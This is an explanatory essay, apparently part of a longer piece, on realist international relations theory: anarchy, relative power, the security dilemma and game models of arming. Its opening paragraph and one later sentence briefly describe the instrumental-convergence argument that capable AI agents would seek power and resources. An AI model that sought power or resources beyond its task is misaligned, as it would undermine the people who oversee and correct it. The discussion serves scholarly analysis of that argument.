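# Offensive realism, the security dilemma and the argument that AI agents would seek power

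## What do realists mean by anarchy, power and survival?

Realism is one of the main schools of thought in international relations, the study of how countries deal with one another. Realists hold that states compete for power, and the structural realists who dominate the school today hold that states do so whatever they ultimately want. On this view, a democracy and a dictatorship will both watch their neighbours' strength and try to add to their own. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence make a similar claim, which they call instrumental convergence. They argue that capable AI agents with almost any goal would seek power, because power would help them achieve it.

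The two literatures developed separately, and realists use several ordinary words in technical senses. A state is a country with its own territory, population and government, and with no legal superior, so France is a state and California is not. Realists write about states as if each were a single person who fears, wants and calculates. This is shorthand for what governments do. A great power is one of the few states strong enough to put up a serious fight against any other, including the strongest. Realist theories deal mainly with great powers because their choices set the conditions in which weaker states live.

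### Anarchy and self-help

To realists, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. Brazil and Uruguay trade every day across a peaceful border, but they still live under anarchy because no body above them has both the responsibility and the means to stop an attack.

Inside a country, someone who hears a burglar downstairs can call the police. If a builder takes her money and never builds the extension, she can sue him, and court officers can collect the debt even if he refuses to pay. She does not have to be stronger than the burglar or the builder. A government that sees a neighbour's army crossing the border has no police to call. It can appeal to the United Nations, which has no army of its own and must ask its members for soldiers, or to its allies, which will decide for themselves whether to come.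 If another state breaks a treaty, the government has no court officers to enforce it.

Realists say that such a government is in a condition of self-help, meaning that it must provide its own protection. Alliances do not end self-help, since a state cannot force its ally to honour the bargain. The Greek historian Thucydides gives an old example in his account of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BCE the Athenians invaded the small island of Melos and told its people to surrender or be destroyed. The Melians answered that their cause was just and that the Spartans, their kin, would help them. The Athenian envoys replied that people settle questions of justice only when both sides are under equal compulsion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, Korab-Karpowicz takes "equal compulsion" to mean subjection to a common law, which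 Athens and Melos did not have. The Melians refused to surrender, and the Athenians destroyed them. Thucydides may not have shared the envoys' outlook. Korab-Karpowicz reads his history as a warning about what happens to a power that drops all restraint, since Athens went on to attack Sicily, overreached and lost the war.

Modern realism took shape after a larger disappointment of the same kind. In the 1920s many scholars and statesmen, whom their critics later called idealists, hoped to prevent another world war through law and international organisation. They founded the League of Nations in 1920, and in 1928 governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war. The United States never joined the League, Japan and Germany left it, and the Second World War began eleven years after the pact. Korab-Karpowicz suggests that this failure perhaps helped realist theory more than any theoretical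 argument did. Realists concluded that a rule against war protects nobody unless somebody can enforce it.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already described the underlying condition in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people living without any government, in what he called a state of nature, would be in a war of every man against every man. By war he meant a standing disposition to fight, which can last through long periods without fighting. People escape by submitting to a sovereign who keeps the peace among them. The sovereigns themselves have submitted to no one, so they remain in a state of nature toward each other. Hobbes did not recommend a world sovereign. He thought the insecurity of states was easier to bear than the insecurity of individuals, because people inside a well-run state can feel fairly safe as long as no fighting breaks out. He also thought states could make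 treaties and recognise rules under anarchy, although he expected them to interpret those rules to their own advantage.

### Absolute and relative power

In most structural realist writing, power means a state's capabilities, which are its armed forces and the wealth, population and technology it can use to build more of them. Absolute power is the amount a state has, and relative power is how that amount compares with what its rivals have.

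A state's absolute and relative power can move in opposite directions. Suppose two rivals, Norland and Merrow, each start with 100 units of military capability. Ten years later Norland has 120 units and Merrow has 150. Norland is stronger than it was, but its share of their combined capability has fallen from 50 percent to 44 percent, and it would now be the weaker side in a war. If a slump instead cut Norland to 90 units and Merrow to 60, Norland would be weaker in absolute terms, but its share would rise to 60 percent.

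Absolute figures are useful to a government planning for hospitals and wages, but a government that fears invasion has to look at relative ones, because whether a hundred tanks can hold a border depends on how many tanks are attacking it. Thucydides reasoned this way about the origins of the Peloponnesian War. He thought its real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this produced in Sparta, rather than the quarrels that immediately preceded the war. Sparta's fear made sense even if it had lost no soldiers, because it became weaker relative to Athens as Athens grew.

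Concern for relative power also affects which bargains states accept. Suppose a trade agreement would raise Norland from 100 to 110 and Merrow from 100 to 130. Both countries would gain, but Norland's share of the total would fall from 50 to about 46 percent. Norland might refuse to sign because its government cannot be sure what Merrow will do with the extra strength. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought states cooperate less than they profitably could because gains may be unequal and because each state is uncertain about what the others intend. Where states must look after themselves, he argued, they put security ahead of economic gain and avoid depending on one another more than they have to.

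### Classical and structural realism

Realists agree on most of this but disagree about why the competition happens. People in Hobbes's state of nature attack one another for gain and glory, which are matters of character. They also attack out of fear, which comes from their situation, because nobody protects them and a neighbour may strike first. Twentieth-century realists separated these two kinds of explanation and built rival theories on them.

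Classical realism explains international politics mainly through human nature. Its best-known statement is *Politics among Nations* (1948) by Hans Morgenthau, who traced conflict to a timeless human lust for power, which he called *animus dominandi*, the desire to dominate. He saw international politics as a struggle for power because all politics is. He held that statesmen think and act in terms of interest defined as power, so an observer can follow their policy without knowing their private motives. He allowed that what counts as power or interest varies with time and culture. He also did not exempt statesmen from morality, and wrote that a purely political man would be a beast and a purely moral man would be a fool.

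Structural realism, often called neorealism, emphasizes the system in which states find themselves. Waltz began developing the theory in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) and worked it out in full in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that war recurs throughout history because there is no world government, and that earlier scholars, who blamed human nature or warlike national ideologies, could not explain this recurrence. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, traces this shift and compares structure in Waltz's theory to the weather, because nobody is to blame for it.

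If every leader on earth lost all desire to dominate overnight, the main cause of conflict in Morgenthau's account would be gone. The main cause in Waltz's account would remain, because each leader would still have to guess what the others might do and would still have nobody to call for help. If there were a world government with an effective police force, Waltz's cause would disappear, but Morgenthau would presumably expect the struggle for power to continue inside the new government.

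Waltz borrowed the form of his theory from microeconomics. Firms differ in their owners, products and reasons for being in business, but competition pushes them toward similar conduct because a firm that ignores its costs for long enough will close. Waltz thought that anarchy presses on states in much the same way, so his theory explains why states with different governments and ideologies behave alike. He did not intend it to explain why a particular government adopted a particular policy, and he conceded that such an abstract picture distorts reality.

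Waltz described the structure of any political system by three features: the principle that orders its parts, the functions those parts perform, and the distribution of capabilities among them. In international politics the ordering principle is anarchy, which on his account has not changed over the centuries. The functions do not vary either, since every state has to provide for its own survival and none can leave defence to a specialist. Only the distribution of capabilities varies, and the number of great powers matters a good deal. Waltz thought a system with two great powers, like that of the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, was more stable than one with several, because each can concentrate on keeping its arms level with its rival's instead of worrying that its allies will change sides.

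Three later positions appear throughout the debate. Defensive realists, among whom scholars now usually place Waltz, add that states are usually safer with limited power. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, calls them satisficers, Herbert Simon's term for people who settle for good enough. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), add that states do best to gain as much relative power as they can, which *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002) takes to imply a struggle without limit. Constructivists, who stand outside realism, argue that shared ideas and identities shape what states want and what anarchy means to them, or as Alexander Wendt put it, "Anarchy is what states make of it."

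### Final and instrumental goals

The realist argument and the argument about AI both depend on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An actor wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. Suppose two people are taking driving lessons, one to visit her grandchildren in a village that has no bus and the other to get to a beach where he can surf. Their final goals differ, but both want a driving licence. The licence is an instrumental goal for each of them, and either would lose interest in it if a train line opened to their destination.

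The same thing can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want money for what it buys, while a miser wants it for its own sake. An observer who sees two people saving hard cannot tell from that alone which is the miser.

In realist theory, survival means that a state continues to exist as an independent state, which is different from the survival of its people. After Russia, Prussia and Austria completed their partition of Poland in 1795, the Polish state disappeared for more than a century, but the Polish people survived. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waltz required only that some states prefer survival to other things they could get in the short run, and that they pursue it with reasonable efficiency. He did not claim that every government always values survival above everything else.

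The two schools of realism disagree about whether states want power for its own sake. Morgenthau treated power as both a means and an end. The French thinker Raymond Aron complained that this left the central concept ambiguous, because if states want power only to get something else, an observer must find out what that is before he can understand what they do. Waltz's states want security, and they watch the distribution of power because their security depends on it.

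## Why would states with different aims all want power, resources and freedom of action?

Aron had a point about Morgenthau, because *Politics among Nations* contains two separate arguments about why states seek power. In one, power is a means. "Whatever the ultimate aims of international politics," Morgenthau wrote, "power is always the immediate aim." In his examples, the crusaders wanted to free the holy places, Woodrow Wilson wanted to make the world safe for democracy, and the Nazis wanted to conquer the world. Their aims differed, but they all needed power to overcome their opponents.

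Morgenthau used "power" to mean control over the minds and actions of other people, which is broader than the military and economic capabilities that structural realists count. A government might get that control with an army, a loan or a persuasive ambassador. He also limited his claim to goals that governments pursue through international politics. He did not think two countries were struggling for power when they signed an extradition treaty or sent each other earthquake relief.

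Morgenthau's claim rests on the fact that most goals depend on what other people do. Nicholas Spykman, a Yale professor writing as the United States entered the Second World War, argued in *America's Strategy in World Politics* (1942) that any association that depends on others to reach its objectives, "however simple its purpose", has to look after its own power as well as its objectives. One of his examples is a labour union. Its members want better wages, which only the employer can grant, so the union has to build its strength. That strength helps even if the union never calls a strike, because an employer who expects a long strike is more likely to settle.

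A union also has a government above it. It can lobby for a minimum wage instead of fighting each employer, and the law limits what either side may do to the other. Spykman thought states were in the position that groups inside a country reach only when central authority breaks down. Governments want naval bases, export markets, limits on immigration and an end to the trade in dangerous drugs, and each of these requires other governments to act or to stay out of the way. Under anarchy, they may press one another by any method, including war. He concluded that a state's primary objective becomes improving its relative power and that "all else is secondary".

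Spykman observed that people value territory, raw materials and industry for their own sake, and that governments also want them as means to power. A state can also improve its position by weakening a rival or protecting a small country between them. Waltz later treated survival in a similar way, as a precondition for any other aim a state might have. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have applied this kind of reasoning to AI agents.

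### Wanting power for its own sake

Morgenthau's other argument concerns the lust for power described in the previous section, which he contrasted with ordinary selfishness in *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946). A hungry man can eat until he is full, but Morgenthau thought the desire to dominate would be satisfied only when there was nobody left to dominate. Rösch, in *Pouvoir, Puissance, and Politics*, considers it superficial to read Morgenthau's concept of power only as a means of self-preservation. He also finds a psychological account of power in Morgenthau's work.

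The two arguments lead to different predictions. Suppose a government stations troops at a dam across the border because it fears that its neighbour will cut off the river. If the neighbour then builds a second channel that it cannot close, a government that only wanted water no longer needs the troops and will probably bring them home to save money, while one that enjoys controlling its neighbour will look for a reason to leave them there. Morgenthau's argument about means requires no assumption about human nature, so someone who rejects his psychology can still accept it.

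Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-born colleague of Spykman's at Yale, accepted that states use power as a means and asked how much power they would want. His essay *The Pole of Power and the Pole of Indifference* (1951), reprinted in his *Discord and Collaboration* (1962), places states on a range from those that pursue power hard to those almost indifferent to it. Wolfers used "power" narrowly, to mean the ability to coerce others or inflict losses on them, and excluded influence gained by offering benefits.

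In Wolfers's account, a state's place on the range depends largely on what it wants and how much resistance it expects. A government that wants its neighbour's land expects resistance and needs the means to overcome it. A government that wants to keep what it has may need a great deal of power if someone threatens it, and very little if nobody does. Wolfers also recognised that some governments put peace or international solidarity ahead of national advantage, and these have less reason to coerce anybody. He cited the sociologist Max Weber's remark that great powers are often expansive but "not necessarily and not always" so.

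Even states that want only safety can want very different amounts of it. Wolfers suggested that countries may come to want more security either because they have long enjoyed it, as the United States had, or because they have recently suffered without it, as France had. He therefore thought that an observer who knows only that power is useful cannot tell how much a particular government will seek.

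### Freedom of action

Military strategists reached a similar conclusion by thinking about fights they could not predict. Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, made freedom of action one of his main themes in *The Principles of War* (1903). He quoted a maxim he credited to the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon, that the art of war is in the end the art of keeping one's freedom of action. By this Foch meant a commander's ability to use his forces as he chooses rather than react to the enemy.

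He illustrated this with the battle of Nachod in 1866. A Prussian corps was coming out of a mountain pass into Bohemia, strung out along a road, when it ran into an Austrian corps. The small Prussian advance guard held a plateau in front of the pass until the main body could come up. If the advance guard had given way, the Prussian commander would have had to fight wherever the Austrians caught him, with whatever troops had arrived. Because it held, he had time to gather his force and decide how to use it.

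A commander wants this freedom before he knows what he will do with it. Suppose he has 30 battalions and must defend two valleys without knowing which one the enemy will attack. If he puts 15 in each, he will meet the attack with 15. If he puts 5 in each and keeps 20 where the two roads meet, he can meet it with 25, if the first 5 hold until the others arrive. The reserve is useful because he doesn't know where he will need it. Foch's commander also gets the purpose of the campaign from his superiors, and he needs freedom of action to carry out whatever they order.

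André Beaufre, a French general, applied the idea to whole states in his *Introduction to Strategy* (1963). He described strategy as a contest between two opposing wills that use force to settle their dispute, and he thought its essence was the struggle for freedom of action. In his view, nuclear weapons had made all-out war between the great powers too dangerous, so what a government could do with its army depended on what its allies, its rivals and foreign opinion would tolerate. A government could therefore gain freedom of action away from the battlefield, for instance by persuading other governments that its cause was just. It could also tie its opponent down with many small restraints, as the Lilliputians tied down Gulliver.

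Beaufre had seen a state lose this freedom first-hand. In 1956 he commanded the French ground forces that landed with the British in Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. The troops were advancing when the United States, which opposed the operation, put pressure on Britain. Speculators were selling the pound, and Washington refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped fighting. Britain agreed to a ceasefire and France had to follow. Although neither country had run short of soldiers, both depended on American goodwill.

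John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the United States Air Force, gave the idea its most general form in "Destruction and Creation" (1976), a short paper that does not discuss war. Boyd observed that people want to survive on their own terms. They can do this only if outside forces don't dictate what they do, so he considered improving one's "capacity for independent action" a basic aim. His argument could apply to an individual, a company or a country.

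Boyd thought people would accept some limits on their independence when they could not overcome an obstacle alone, and would pool their skills in a nation, a corporation, a union or a mafia. If the group stops helping them, they may leave it and join another. However, when resources are scarce, a group that improves its capacity for independent action reduces that of others. If two villages draw on the same water and one digs a deeper well, that village can plant whatever it likes next year, but the other will have fewer crops to choose from.

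### Trade as a source of leverage

A state can also gain power over another through trade. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways this happens. Through the supply effect, imports strengthen a country by giving it goods, including materials for weapons, that it could not make as cheaply or at all. Through the influence effect, a country gains power over its trading partners because it can stop trading with them.

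Suppose a large country buys most of a small country's tobacco. The small country's farmers plant more of it, and its merchants stop looking for other customers. If the large country then stops buying, the farmers have to sell elsewhere at a lower price or change crops, and many will go bankrupt before they manage it. The threat of that loss gives the large country leverage, which grows as the small country finds it harder to adjust. The large country may have begun buying only because the tobacco was good, and may find a use for its leverage years later in a dispute about something else.

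Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. If the two governments had quarrelled and stopped trading, most Germans would hardly have noticed, but Bulgaria would have had to replace most of its customers and suppliers at once.

Leverage of this kind does not always get a government what it wants. In a 1978 essay criticising his own book, Hirschman argued that the larger country often neglects the relationship because it matters so little to it, while the smaller country watches it closely and has a strong incentive to find other partners. A country with less power can therefore put more effort into using what it has.

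### Japan's oil in 1941

By the end of the 1930s Japan had built a large modern navy and was fighting a long war in China. It produced less than a tenth of the oil it used and bought roughly four-fifths of its supply from the United States, which opposed the war. In Hirschman's terms, American oil had made Japan stronger but also let Washington weaken it by cutting off the supply.

Japan's leaders knew this and looked for another source. The nearest large one was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. They tried to negotiate a long-term supply, but the Dutch colonial authorities would not agree to the quantities and terms they wanted, and the talks failed in June 1941. In July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which put their aircraft and ships within reach of the East Indies and British Malaya.

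President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch followed. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all oil sales, but American officials did not release the money Japan needed to pay for the oil, and by August the shipments had ended. Japan had moved south partly to depend less on American oil, but the move led to the loss of that oil before Japan had a replacement.

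From then on, Japan's timetable depended on its oil stockpile. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor at the end of July that Japan had oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Japan used up more of it with every month of negotiation, while the United States was building ships. In November Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, warned that in two years Japan's ships would stop moving and the country would sink to the rank of a third-class nation. Japan's leaders did not expect to defeat the United States outright, but many of them thought that if war was coming, they had a better chance in 1941 than in 1943.

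The need for oil then led Japan further from its original aim and into a war with the United States, which had been selling it most of its oil. Japan needed oil to win in China, and it planned to seize the East Indies to get it. Its planners believed that the United States would probably fight to stop them, so they decided to take the American-held Philippines, which lay beside the shipping route from the Indies to Japan, and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

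The shortage still left Japan a choice. It could probably have had its oil back if it had agreed to the American demand to withdraw from China and Indochina. Tojo and the army refused because withdrawing meant abandoning what they had fought for since 1937. A government that cared less about China could have faced the same shortage without going to war. Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942, but American submarines sank so many tankers that by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan. After the war Japan grew rich on imported oil without controlling the countries that produced it, although it did so under American military protection.

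### Does "power" mean anything in particular?

If "power" means whatever helps an actor reach its goals, the claim that all states want power is trivially true and cannot be used to predict what a state will do. Holsti (1964), in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, shared Aron's complaint that Morgenthau's use of the term was ambiguous, and concluded that it was unclear what the concept explained. He doubted that the phrase "struggle for power" helps much in understanding relations between Norway and Sweden, or that wanting power explains the main objectives of Switzerland or Chad.

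Morgenthau could have answered that he never claimed all states were equally involved in international politics, since he put the United States and the Soviet Union at one extreme and Monaco at the other. But he also defined politics as a struggle for power, so he could classify any peaceful dealing between governments as non-political. Wolfers objected that under such a definition a single foreign policy is political where it concerns power and non-political otherwise.

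Holsti distinguished influence, which is getting another state to act as one wishes, from the capabilities a state uses to get it. He thought influence was an instrumental goal for most governments. He insisted that a capability is always a capability to do something. In his example, an unarmed man tells a bank clerk to hand over her money and she refuses, but when he comes back with a pistol, she complies. The pistol gives him influence over the clerk, but it would not help him persuade a publisher that his novel is good.

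The claim can be tested if the means that states will want are specified in advance. Oil, money, ships and reliable allies help with a wide range of aims, so we can predict that many governments will want them and then check whether they do. Some of these predictions will fail. Under Wolfers's narrow definition of power, we may find states that want little of it, and under Holsti's, we may find states with no reason to seek influence over each other. For example, Holsti saw little need for Iceland to try to influence Uganda.

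### States that give up power

Some governments have given up substantial means of coercion. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has not restored it. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them around 1990 before disclosing that they had existed.

Costa Rica abolished its army and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. These decisions are hard to explain if states always want more power, but easier if power is only a means to other aims. An army costs money and may overthrow the government that pays for it, and Costa Rica could expect outside help if a neighbour attacked. South Africa's government saw less need for its nuclear weapons once the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. The weapons also made it harder to improve relations with countries that had isolated South Africa.

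It is better to accept that each government decided the drawbacks of a particular means of coercion had come to outweigh its benefits. Costa Rica did gain prestige, and South Africa gained diplomatic acceptance. But if such gains count as power, any surrender of power can be redescribed as a gain of some other kind, and the claim that states seek power becomes empty again.

### How much power is enough?

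The cost of power also limits what a state will seek. Suppose foreign boats fish illegally in an island's waters, and each patrol boat costs the island's government 10 million dollars a year to run. The first patrol boat would save 50 million dollars' worth of fish a year, the second another 20 million and the third another 5 million. The third would be useful, but it would cost more than it saved, so the government should stop at two.

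Spykman concluded from the usefulness of power that everything else is secondary, but that does not follow. A government that sacrificed all its other aims to increase its power would have nothing left to use the power for. Wolfers cited a more moderate rule from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought a country should match its power to its commitments and keep "a comfortable surplus" in reserve. The surplus allows for the unforeseen needs that concerned Foch, but a government that follows this rule can decide that it has enough power.

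The island's calculation is simple because fishermen do not build warships in response to a patrol boat, but a rival government might. Holsti imagined an Indian government that wants American arms for defence but does not ask for them because it fears that Pakistan would respond by building up its own forces. The arms would be useful to India if nothing else changed, but India could end up no safer once Pakistan responded.

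## How can two states that want only safety come to threaten each other?

Holsti's imaginary Indian government gave up the arms it wanted because it foresaw how Pakistan would react. Many governments buy the arms anyway, and two states can end up threatening each other although neither wants anything the other has. Realists call this a security dilemma. The steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them worry about attack and so acquire power, which alarms their neighbours, who do the same. Herz thought societies had faced the problem throughout history, and that the nuclear standoff of his day was only its most extreme form.

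A householder can put bars on her windows without threatening anyone but burglars, an example the American political scientist Robert Jervis gives in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Governments have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained to the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British navy could already attack German colonies and merchant ships.

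Territory can work in the same way. A state takes land beyond its border to keep enemies at a distance, and then it needs to protect the new land too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that about every five years he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

### Fear that the other side cannot see

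The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave a psychological account of the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951). A man knows that he means his neighbour no harm and wants only to be safe. He forgets that the neighbour cannot see into his mind, so when the neighbour takes precautions, the man sees no innocent reason for them and concludes that the neighbour is hostile. Butterfield called this Hobbesian fear, and thought it could produce a terrible war without a great criminal on either side. Herz had blamed the lack of a world government, but Butterfield put more of the blame on human nature.

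Jervis found a clear case in the United States Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty, just as only burglars need to fear a law against burglary. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to attack. Neither man considered that Soviet leaders might really fear an alliance of their strongest rivals. Jervis adds that governments that reason this way consider how much weapons cost but not how other states will react to them, so when in doubt they buy more.

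A government can avoid the mistake Butterfield described and still face the dilemma. It may understand that its rival is probably just frightened, but decide to arm because it cannot be certain.

### A game with two states

Suppose Norland and Merrow must each decide whether to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for a state that wants only safety.

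| | Merrow holds back | Merrow arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland holds back** | 4 for each | Norland 0, Merrow 3 |
| **Norland arms** | Norland 3, Merrow 0 | 2 for each |

If neither state arms, both are safe and keep their money. If only one arms, it is also safe but has paid for weapons it did not need, and the other is at its mercy. If both arm, both have paid and any quarrel between them is more dangerous.

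Let p be Norland's estimate of the chance that Merrow will arm. If Norland holds back, it can expect 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, which is 4 − 4p. If it arms, it can expect 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, which is 3 − p. Holding back is at least as good as arming when 4 − 4p ≥ 3 − p, which means p is at most one third. Norland would most like both states to hold back, but it will do so itself only if it thinks Merrow is at least twice as likely to hold back as to arm.

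Merrow may be a greedy state, which would expand even if it were safe and will arm whatever Norland does. Suppose Norland puts the chance of this at 20 percent. Otherwise Merrow is a security-seeker like Norland, but it may still arm out of fear. If Norland thinks a security-seeking Merrow would do so 15 percent of the time, the total chance that Merrow arms is 20 percent plus 15 percent of 80 percent, or 32 percent. Norland can then expect a payoff of 2.72 from holding back and 2.68 from arming, so it holds back.

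Now suppose Norland thinks fear would make a security-seeking Merrow arm 25 percent of the time. The total chance that Merrow arms rises to 40 percent, so holding back is worth 2.40 to Norland and arming is worth 2.60, and Norland arms. Merrow is no more likely to be greedy than before, but Norland now thinks it is more likely to arm out of fear. Norland will arm whenever it thinks a security-seeking Merrow would do so more than one time in six.

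Merrow makes the same calculation about Norland. If it concludes that even a peaceful Norland will arm, it will arm too, so a security-seeking Merrow arms every time instead of a quarter of the time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2023) analyse a general version of this game in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. When each side puts the chance that the other is greedy below the threshold, security-seekers may all hold back or may all arm, because either choice makes sense if everyone expects it. If either side puts that chance above the threshold, they all arm. Even if Merrow trusts Norland, it will expect a suspicious Norland to arm, and will arm in turn.

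### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In Jervis's version they all prefer stag, so a hunter with no other reason to leave will do so only if he thinks somebody else might. But Jervis points out that a man who will starve unless he eats today may go for the rabbit even if he has great faith in his companions.

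Changing one number turns the stag hunt into the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Norland would like to dominate Merrow, so that arming alone is worth 5 to it instead of 3. Arming now gives Norland 5 instead of 4 if Merrow holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if Merrow arms. Norland does better by arming either way, so a promise from Merrow to hold back would not change its choice. If both states have these payoffs and play only once, both arm and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. If they expect to meet again many times, each has a reason to hold back to keep the other cooperating, and Jervis thinks we can then treat the game much like a stag hunt.

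A state that seeks only security therefore needs to know which game its rival is playing and to notice that mutual restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. A British line alone would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, and a Russian line alone would give Russia a considerable offensive one. If both countries built, the lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The writer recommended building and, as Jervis observes, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

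### How bad is it to be caught unprepared?

Suppose new weapons make attack easier, so that holding back while the other side arms is worth minus 2 instead of 0. Holding back is now worth 4 − 6p on average and arming is still worth 3 − p, so Norland holds back only if p is one fifth or less. The chance that Merrow is greedy is already 20 percent, so any added chance that Merrow will arm out of fear makes Norland arm. Even the calmer Norland, which held back when it put the total chance of Merrow arming at 32 percent, would now arm.

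If Norland were an island with a strong economy, holding back while Merrow armed might be worth 1. The threshold would then be one half, and Norland could hold back even if it thought there was a 40 percent chance that Merrow would arm.

Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was surrounded by sea and had little fear of revolution at home, so it could feel safe while ignoring small disturbances on the Continent and waiting until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would already be in grave danger by then. It had to threaten others to feel safe, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller states. British leaders rejected this claim.

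### Offense and defense

Geography and weapons together set the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis breaks it down into two questions, one of which is how much a state has to spend to cancel out each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If Merrow and Norland can each cancel a dollar with 60 cents, an arms race dies away. When Norland spends an extra 100 million dollars, Merrow answers with 60 million, Norland with 36 million and Merrow with about 22 million, and their total extra spending never passes 250 million. If it takes 1.20 dollars instead, the answers are 120 million, 144 million and about 173 million, and they keep growing until one state runs out of money or goes to war.

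The other question is whether a state is better off striking first or waiting, given the forces it has. This matters most in a crisis. If striking first wins the war, a government that expects an attack has a strong reason to attack first, and it knows that its rival does too.

Jervis uses 1914 to show what happens when governments believe the offense has the advantage. Bismarck's wars of the 1860s and 1870s had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most statesmen expected the next war to be the same. They recruited allies in advance, because they expected to have no time to find them later, and they spent heavily on arms. When the crisis came, each side thought that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilisation. There was no such hurry at sea, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns favored the defender, and each navy prepared to defend itself. Trenches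 and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage on land too, but the armies didn't know it. Jervis says that if they had, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, which would have made nobody less safe.

He also asks whether a government can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot cross a border, so a state that builds one gives its neighbours little to fear, but tanks can be used to hold a position or to take one. Jervis combines the two variables to get four cases.

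| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. A state can protect itself only in ways that threaten others, and gains by striking first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. One state's arms add more to its own safety than they take from its neighbour's. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart** | There is no security dilemma, but there is still danger. A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by its choice of weapons, and an aggressor's choice gives warning, but attack pays. | The safest case. Peaceful states can defend themselves cheaply without alarming anybody. |

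Real situations are often hard to assign to one of these cases. In October 1973 the Egyptian army used anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to keep Israeli aircraft away while it crossed the Suez Canal and attacked. Governments also act on what they believe about the balance between offense and defense, and the generals of 1914 believed that attack had the advantage.

### Spirals and deterrence

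In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposite accounts of how threats lead to war. In the spiral model, both states want security. Each arms because it fears the other, the other takes this as hostility and arms further, and they may end up in a war neither wanted. The remedy is to reassure the other side. In the deterrence model, one state is greedy and looks for weakness. If its opponent holds back or makes concessions, the greedy state concludes it can take more, so restraint invites attack and the opponent should stand firm.

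A government therefore has to know its rival's motives before it can choose a policy, because firmness frightens a state that wants only security and concessions encourage a greedy one. Jervis thinks the British made the second mistake in the 1930s. Many of them saw the First World War as a spiral and were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with what it had, but Hitler's Germany was not. During the Cold War, many American officials tended instead to see their rival as expansionist. American military officers at one time disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Less than twenty years later, by the mid-1970s, 36 percent of officers in one survey thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

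Even afterwards, historians cannot always tell whether a state wanted safety or expansion. The First World War is the standard example of a spiral, but the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had wanted to expand all along. In the survey *Causes of War* (2024), the economists Baliga and Sjöström see the long argument over his view as a sign that a state's true motives are hard to discover.

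The word "spiral" also covers two kinds of conflict. In the game above, Norland armed because it correctly judged a 40 percent risk to be too high, whereas Butterfield's man misjudged his neighbour. Course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and call those that come from security competition tragic spirals. Better understanding between governments could prevent many of the conflicts that feed on misperception, but would do less to prevent tragic spirals.

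### Misread signals

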